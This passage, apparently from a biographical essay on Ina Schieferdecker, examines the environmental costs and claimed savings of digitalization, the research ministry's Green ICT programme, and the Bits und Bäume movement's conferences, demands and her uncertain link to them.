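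Environmental monitoring uses sensors, satellites and software to track the condition of air, water and forests. A city that measures its air street by street can see whether a traffic rule works. Better forecasts, including those made with AI, can also help people respond to floods or heat. But measurements help only if someone has the power and the will to act on them, as the Bundestag's discussion of Brazil's forest fires showed. The sensors also use electricity and eventually become waste.

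Sustainability indicators would let developers and funders judge a technology before it spreads. Schieferdecker returned to this idea in 2024 with her five-star rating for AI systems. However, people may improve a score instead of the thing it measures, as can happen with PUE. A data centre that uses 100 units of electricity for computing and 50 for cooling has a PUE of 1.5. If the operator switches off idle servers, computing may fall to 80 units and cooling to 45. Total consumption then drops from 150 units to 125, but the PUE worsens to 1.56.

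### How much digital technology saves

All these remedies address the burdens that digital systems themselves create. Schieferdecker and the council also hoped that digitalization would bring savings elsewhere in the economy, but Hilty and Bieser both think people have promised too much.

Hilty's main example is air travel. In a 1999 survey of Swedish companies, 45 per cent of the employees who responded had already avoided business trips by meeting online, and one firm had replaced more than a third of its flights. By Hilty's figures, a passenger could hold video conferences for about 1,000 working days before causing as many emissions as one return flight from Zurich to New York. Yet the number of air passengers worldwide grew 2.55-fold between 1999 and 2017. Digital technology contributed to this growth because online price comparison intensified competition among cheap airlines.

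This shows that video conferencing did not reduce total flying, though people might have flown even more without it. The pandemic was a better test. Domestic air travel in Germany has since stayed at roughly half its 2019 level, and online meetings are probably one reason, along with higher ticket prices and fewer flights. So the technology can replace travel on a large scale, but people changed their habits only when the pandemic forced them to.

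Bieser questions forecasts such as the estimate by the industry association Bitkom and the consultancy Accenture that digital technology could save Germany up to 50 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2030, about 7 per cent of its 2022 emissions. With faster digitalization, they estimate up to 72 million. He counters by pointing to the rebound effect and, like Santarius, to the advertising business of online platforms. He also presents an assessment by the economist Steffen Lange in which the gains and burdens of digitalization roughly cancel out.

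In *Metastudie „Nachhaltigkeitseffekte der Digitalisierung“*, a review for the research ministry, Stede, Treperman and colleagues (2024) explain how such forecasts become too high. They searched about 6,000 publications from 2019 to 2023 and found only about 200 with relevant figures that applied to Germany or Europe. Most of these calculate what a technology could save, but few subtract the footprint of making the equipment or allow for rebound. Many are case studies under special conditions, so nobody knows whether the results would hold across a whole country. Adding up such numbers gives an upper limit, and presenting it as a forecast is misleading.

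The IEA's figures for AI have the same difficulty. The agency calculated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, several times what it expected data centres to emit. But it warned that nothing yet made this likely, and that rebound effects could reduce the savings.

Digital systems still save resources by reducing specific, measurable kinds of waste. Stede and colleagues found the best evidence in energy and buildings. Smart meters combined with prices that change during the day encourage households to use electricity when it is plentiful, and automatic controls prevent the heating of empty rooms. Farmers can use digital monitoring to apply less water and pesticide.

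Greener computing saves the Federal Employment Agency 12,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth 1.68 million euros, according to RIFS, a sustainability research institute in Potsdam. The institute also reports a saving of 19,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, but that would be almost 1.6 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, more than a lignite power station emits. Unless the emissions figure includes something besides electricity, it is several times too high.

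A real saving can also be too small to matter. Gensch (2019) of the Öko-Institut reports that reading books, newspapers and magazines on a tablet causes only about 30 per cent of the environmental burden of print, but he rates internet television and music streaming as about 500 times more relevant. He concludes that digital changes in private consumption are neutral at best overall.

One of Schieferdecker's talks was about Industry 4.0. A study reported by idw found that digitalized firms become more willing to shift production to times when renewable electricity is available, which helps stabilize the grid. But the researchers concluded that Industry 4.0 will improve the environment only with political support, which agrees with Schieferdecker's call for incentives and regulation. Hilty goes further and doubts that any economy can be sustainable until people question the mechanisms that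 force it to grow.

### Green computing research at the ministry

From October 2019 Schieferdecker could influence research funding. Her department at the research ministry was responsible for fields including microelectronics, communication and AI, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Prof. Dr. Ina Schieferdecker*. The ministry funded green computing in these years under an initiative called Green ICT (information and communications technology).

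It began with a competition for energy-saving electronics, which the ministry opened to universities and research institutes on 6 May 2020, according to edacentrum's *BMBF-Innovationswettbewerb „Elektronik für energiesparsame IKT“ für Hoschschulen und Forschungseinrichtungen*. The ministry's *FAQ Bekanntmachung* explains that entrants could receive up to 250,000 euros for nine months to plan a larger project with industry.

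On 1 August 2022, a group of Fraunhofer and Leibniz research institutes used a much larger ministry grant of 34 million euros to start a competence centre called Green ICT @ FMD, as Fraunhofer IPMS's *Launch of the Competence Center Green ICT @ FMD* announced. Over three and a half years they built test facilities for sensor networks, communication systems and electronics production, where companies could measure the energy use and carbon footprint of new hardware and software. They also worked on life cycle assessment and trained students and engineers.

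Forschungsfabrik Mikroelektronik Deutschland claims in its closing announcement, *Mit Green ICT @ FMD zur ökologisch nachhaltigen Transformation der Digitalisierung* (2026), that the facilities measurably accelerated green innovation, but it gives no figure for the energy or materials saved. The German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) is studying the resource use of digitalization as a whole. Its *Digitalisierung und Ressourcen (DigitalRessourcen)* (2025) describes a second phase that runs until 2027 and includes a case study on AI.

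Schieferdecker's influence on the ministry's programme is uncertain. The programme fits what she had told the council about the neglect of sustainability in research funding, and it fell within her department's subjects while she was in charge. But Green ICT was part of the government's Climate Action Programme 2030, which the cabinet adopted on 9 October 2019, eight days after she took office, so others must have prepared most of that wider programme before she arrived. She has no documented statement about Green ICT, and her known connection with it is the post she held.

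## The Bits und Bäume movement and her part in it

Schieferdecker worked on these questions in official bodies, first the council and then the ministry, and campaigners took them up outside those bodies. Ten organizations held the first Bits und Bäume conference (also written Bits & Bäume) at TU Berlin on 17 and 18 November 2018.

### Why the groups organized together

Environmental, development and digital-rights groups had mostly worked separately, as Bossmann (2019) explains in *Abschlussbericht über Bits & Bäume*, the final report to the foundation that funded the conference. Digital-rights groups defended privacy and civil liberties, environmental groups defended nature, and development groups campaigned for fair trade with poorer countries, but their subjects increasingly overlapped.

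An electricity grid that runs on wind and sun, for example, has to match demand to the weather, and smart meters help by reporting each household's consumption at short intervals. The same readings reveal when people get up, go out and go on holiday. An environmental group may want grid operators to have data that a privacy group may want to keep in the home. The organizers held a panel on this conflict, titled "How much data does saving the world cost?" In Bits & Bäume's *Program Preview* (2018), they argued against playing environmental benefits off against data protection.

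Sometimes the two aims support each other. Bossmann writes that effective data protection can also help the environment. She doesn't explain how, but one likely way is by making personalized advertising less effective, since it relies on data about users.

Tilman Santarius and Constanze Kurz opened the conference together. In the conference book, Höfner and Frick's *Was Bits und Bäume verbindet*, they gave four reasons for joining forces: to secure human rights, respect the planet's limits, overcome capitalism and gain strength by acting together. They pointed out that the UN had divided human rights between two treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Digital-rights groups focused on the first and sustainability groups on the second.

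Höfner and Frick also saw a practical benefit. Many environmentalists needed to learn how digital applications work before they could argue about their consequences. Programmers could learn to consider the social and ecological effects of technology and draw on the environmental movement's decades of political campaigning.

### The organizers and the conference

Two of the ten organizers came from the environmental movement: the German Nature Conservation Ring (DNR), an umbrella organization, and BUND, the German branch of Friends of the Earth. Germanwatch works on both environment and development, and Brot für die Welt is the Protestant churches' development agency. Three organizers came from the digital side: the Chaos Computer Club, Europe's largest hackers' association; the Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland, which promotes open data; and FIfF, an association of computer professionals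 for peace and social responsibility. The Institute for Ecological Economy Research (IÖW) and Konzeptwerk Neue Ökonomie, a group that seeks an economy that doesn't depend on growth, contributed economic expertise. TU Berlin was both an organizer and the host.

An early call for contributions, FIfF-Kommunikation's *Bits & Bäume* (2018), listed an eleventh organizer, PowerShift, which campaigns on trade and raw materials. PowerShift is missing from the later lists, though Santarius and Kurz still counted eleven organizations in 2019.

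The organizers had planned for 700 to 800 participants and 60 speakers. After receiving about 240 proposals, they enlarged the programme to 130 events with 400 speakers. Twelve events could run at once, in five lecture halls and seven workshop rooms. Three part-time employees and 60 volunteers ran it. The German Federal Environmental Foundation (DBU) paid for much of it, and the research ministry contributed through the projects of individual organizers.

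The organizers set seven themes in advance:

- the material basis of digitalization, including energy, mining and working conditions
- alternative ways of running an economy, such as cooperatives and open source
- ways to unite environmental and digital politics
- the "very big questions", among them faith in technology, surveillance and automation
- cities and the countryside, with energy, transport and citizen participation
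- data and the environment
- digital capitalism, meaning the power of data companies and the future of work.

Many proposals covered resource use and the energy transition, but few people offered sessions on farming. As a result, Bossmann thought, farming got too little attention given how fast it was adopting digital technology.

She counts 1,700 participants. A press release by Bits & Bäume (2018) gives more than 1,700, including contributors. TU Berlin's *Buch zur Vernetzungs-Konferenz „Bits & Bäume“ erscheint* (2019) gives nearly 2,000, and a later review on the Bits & Bäume website gives more than 2,000. None of these sources explains the difference. The lower figure is safer because the organizers published it the day after the conference and repeated it to their funder eight months later.

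### What the participants thought

About a quarter of the participants, 434 people, answered the organizers' survey. Almost half of them had spoken, run a workshop or a stall, or helped out, so they were probably more committed than the average visitor. By Bossmann's count, 58 per cent were active in environmental, climate or nature protection, 39 per cent in the tech scene and 23 per cent in social justice and development work.

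The mixture seems to have worked. Of those surveyed, 58 per cent found the sessions they attended evenly balanced between technical and environmental topics, and the rest were split almost equally over which side got too much attention. Bossmann reports that 80 per cent had met people or organizations worth staying in touch with, but it is generous to count these contacts as new alliances, since only about 11 per cent had arranged to meet again or were planning a joint project.

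Some respondents complained that the organizers had involved politics and business too little. Others disliked the division of technology firms into good and bad, or wanted a more scientific discussion and more concrete uses of technology against social and environmental problems. Bossmann doesn't say how many made each complaint.

The complaint about business is partly justified. About 27 per cent of the respondents worked for companies, but few digital companies took part as organisations, and Bossmann herself had expected more medium-sized firms and start-ups. Politics and business both had some place in the Saturday timetable published by Bits & Bäume (2018), which includes a conversation with the environment ministry and a workshop on what companies can contribute. It also includes a brainstorming session for a campaign to break up Facebook, so it is easy to see why some visitors thought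 large firms had been judged before the discussion began.

### The demands and her proposals

The organizers presented joint demands at the closing session. Bossmann counts ten, but the printed version, Bits & Bäume's *Eine andere Digitalisierung ist möglich!* (2019), has eleven numbered points. The table lists them alongside the proposals from Schieferdecker's talks and those from Messner and other council members.

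| Subject | The organizers' demands of 2018 | Schieferdecker, Messner and the council |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (1) | Common good instead of a one-sided growth agenda; modest lifestyles | Sustainability within natural limits (council) |
| Democracy (2) | Decentralized participation and open innovation | Citizens who know enough to take part in decisions (council) |
| Privacy (3) | Data protection at home and worldwide | A binding UN privacy convention (council) |
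| Platforms (4) | Break up monopolies; compulsory interface between social networks | Urgent use of competition law (Messner); a guaranteed choice of networks (Schlacke) |
| Education (5) | Knowledge about technology as a public good | Digital education and digital commons (council) |
| Poorer countries (6–8) | Their own path to digitalization; fair trade rules; duties of care in mining and production | A UN charter and world summit (council) |
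| Software (9–10) | Liability for defects; updates for the life of a device; release of the source code afterwards | No known counterpart |
| Devices (11) | Repairable and recyclable products; much longer guarantees; no planned obsolescence | Right to repair, circular economy (Schieferdecker) |
| Research money (11) | Only for open-source products | More weight for sustainability (Schieferdecker, according to Göpel) |
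| Measurement | None | Digital footprints, monitoring, indicators (Schieferdecker) |

Schieferdecker and the organizers agreed most closely on devices. Both wanted to end planned obsolescence and make repair a normal option. The organizers added details missing from her slides, such as spare parts, tools and know-how for everyone, and public money for repair cafés, where volunteers help people mend their things.

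The movement also wanted manufacturers to supply security updates for as long as the hardware lasts, and to publish the source code when support ends so that other programmers could take over. The demand leaves open how long hardware "lasts", since a phone's useful life often ends because the updates stop. Lawmakers would have to set a number of years for each type of product.

The organizers also wanted software makers to be liable for the risks their products cause. The EU has since revised its product liability directive to cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property and lost private data.

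The proposed interface between social networks would let users of different networks exchange messages, as people already do with e-mail. Bossmann reports that the organizers themselves chose Twitter as their main social media channel because their organizations and audiences were already there. Messner and Schlacke also wanted competition and choice, but the organizers specified the technical means. The Digital Markets Act now requires the largest messaging services, but not social networks, to open themselves to competitors.

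Schieferdecker and the organizers would probably have disagreed most sharply about research money. She wanted funders to give sustainability more weight, while the organizers wanted to restrict public research money to open-source products, so that everyone could use what taxpayers had paid for. The ministry could hardly have run its Green ICT programme as it did under such a rule, because companies have less reason to develop a new chip design with a public institute if they have to publish it.

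The two sides also differed on growth. The organizers rejected a digital policy that mainly serves growth and called for sufficiency, or being content with enough. The council also believed in absolute limits but relied mostly on prices, efficiency and renewable energy. Santarius and Kurz's aim of overcoming capitalism is not among the eleven demands. Schieferdecker and Messner seem unlikely to adopt it, since they published a version of their essay in a volume on renewing the social market economy.

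Schieferdecker went further than the organizers on measurement. They demanded that digitalization contribute to climate protection but proposed no way to check whether it does. Her product footprints and indicators could supply the figures. The council also paid far more attention to artificial intelligence. The organizers' eleven demands include nothing on AI or on the electricity that data centres use, although the conference had a theme on the material basis of digitalization.

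### What is known of her involvement

Schieferdecker's one documented link to the people behind the conference is a book launch. IÖW's *Neuerscheinung* (2018), a press release of 16 February, announced that she would appear with Steffen Lange, Santarius and the social psychologist Harald Welzer in Berlin on 7 March, but it does not confirm that she attended. Lange and Santarius were presenting *Smarte grüne Welt?*, their book on how digitalization affects energy use, consumption, jobs and inequality. Santarius later helped organize the November conference and spoke at its opening.

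No known source says that Schieferdecker helped organize Bits und Bäume. The press release of 19 November names one representative for each of the ten organizers, and TU Berlin's is Santarius. The university signed the demands through its department for social-ecological transformation, where he worked. Schieferdecker held a chair in computer science at the same university, but that does not make her an organizer.

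No known source establishes that she spoke there, either. The advance announcement, Bits & Bäume's *Nachhaltige Digitalisierung gemeinsam gestalten* (2018), advertised Pat Mooney, Claude Kabemba, Jenny Chan and Kurz as the main names. Schieferdecker's name does not appear in the Saturday timetable, but the layout cuts off many lists of speakers after the first one or two. The contents list of the 2019 conference book does not include her as an author either, but this is weak evidence that she did not speak, because the conference had 400 speakers and the book has just over 50 authors.

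She may therefore have appeared on the Sunday or in a workshop. The printed programme, the Sunday timetable or her own list of talks might record it. The Chaos Computer Club's recordings would help only if she spoke in one of the five lecture halls, because the club did not film the workshops.

Two later connections could be mistaken for evidence that she took part in the movement. The research ministry helped pay for the 2018 conference, but she did not start work there until October 2019. A 2023 press release for the second Bits & Bäume book lists the Weizenbaum Institute, which she had co-directed, as a member of the alliance, but she had left the institute almost four years earlier. Her views resemble the movement's in many respects, but that does not make her a member, and calling her a founder or speaker of Bits und Bäume would require a record of that role.

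### From one conference to a movement

The organizers kept working together after 2018. They used crowdfunding to publish the conference book under an open licence in July 2019, and netzpolitik.org's series *Was Bits und Bäume verbindet* brought some of its chapters to more readers. One of these chapters is Lorenz Hilty's essay on why digitalization has not reduced the use of materials.

The second conference, in Berlin in the autumn of 2022, had 13 organizers and 2,500 participants, according to idw. According to Deutscher Naturschutzring's *Bits & Bäume reloaded* (2023), the DNR coordinated it with Santarius's department at TU Berlin. The list of demands had grown from eleven to more than 60, under five themes, and Bits & Bäume addressed them to the German government, the EU and actors worldwide. Rising energy consumption, absent from the first list, now appeared in the opening appeal as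 a factor that worsens existing crises. A longer list can cover more, but it makes the alliance's priorities harder for a minister to identify.

A second book, *Shaping Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society*, followed in 2023 with 28 contributions by 68 authors. The alliance also issued demands for the February 2025 federal election.

In *Für eine selbstbestimmte und gemeinwohlorientierte Digitalisierung in NRW in den planetaren Grenzen* (2026), the regional group Bits & Bäume NRW told politicians in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia that a call for sustainable digitalization could hardly surprise anyone any more. The group held its own conference in early March, where citizens, researchers and politicians were to discuss how to run data centres sustainably and without depending on foreign companies.

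AI has made data centres one of the movement's main subjects. On 13 April 2026, the movement held an evening event in Berlin with a research group from the Weizenbaum Institute on "contesting, resisting and reimagining" data centres. The invitation, Bits & Bäume's *Reclaim the Cloud!* (2026), cited the billions that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google were investing in very large sites for generative AI.

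The movement held its community summit in Berlin on 6 June 2026. There, Glawatzki, Kannengießer and Mollen (2026) presented the North Rhine-Westphalia group's work in *Digitalisierung gemeinsam nachhaltig gestalten*. For the closing panel, the organizers invited Marina Köhn of the German Environment Agency, the sociologist Melanie Jaeger-Erben and Rainer Rehak of FIfF, a founding member of Bits und Bäume. According to Bits & Bäume's announcement, *Abschluss* (2026), they were to discuss resistance to data centres and a future "with or without AI".

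These are topics for debate, and the movement has not necessarily taken a position against AI. But the topics differ from those of Schieferdecker's recent work. Her 2024 five-star rating helps developers make an AI system more sustainable once they have decided to build it. The campaigners are also discussing whether to build such systems at all, and whether people who live near a planned data centre should try to stop it.
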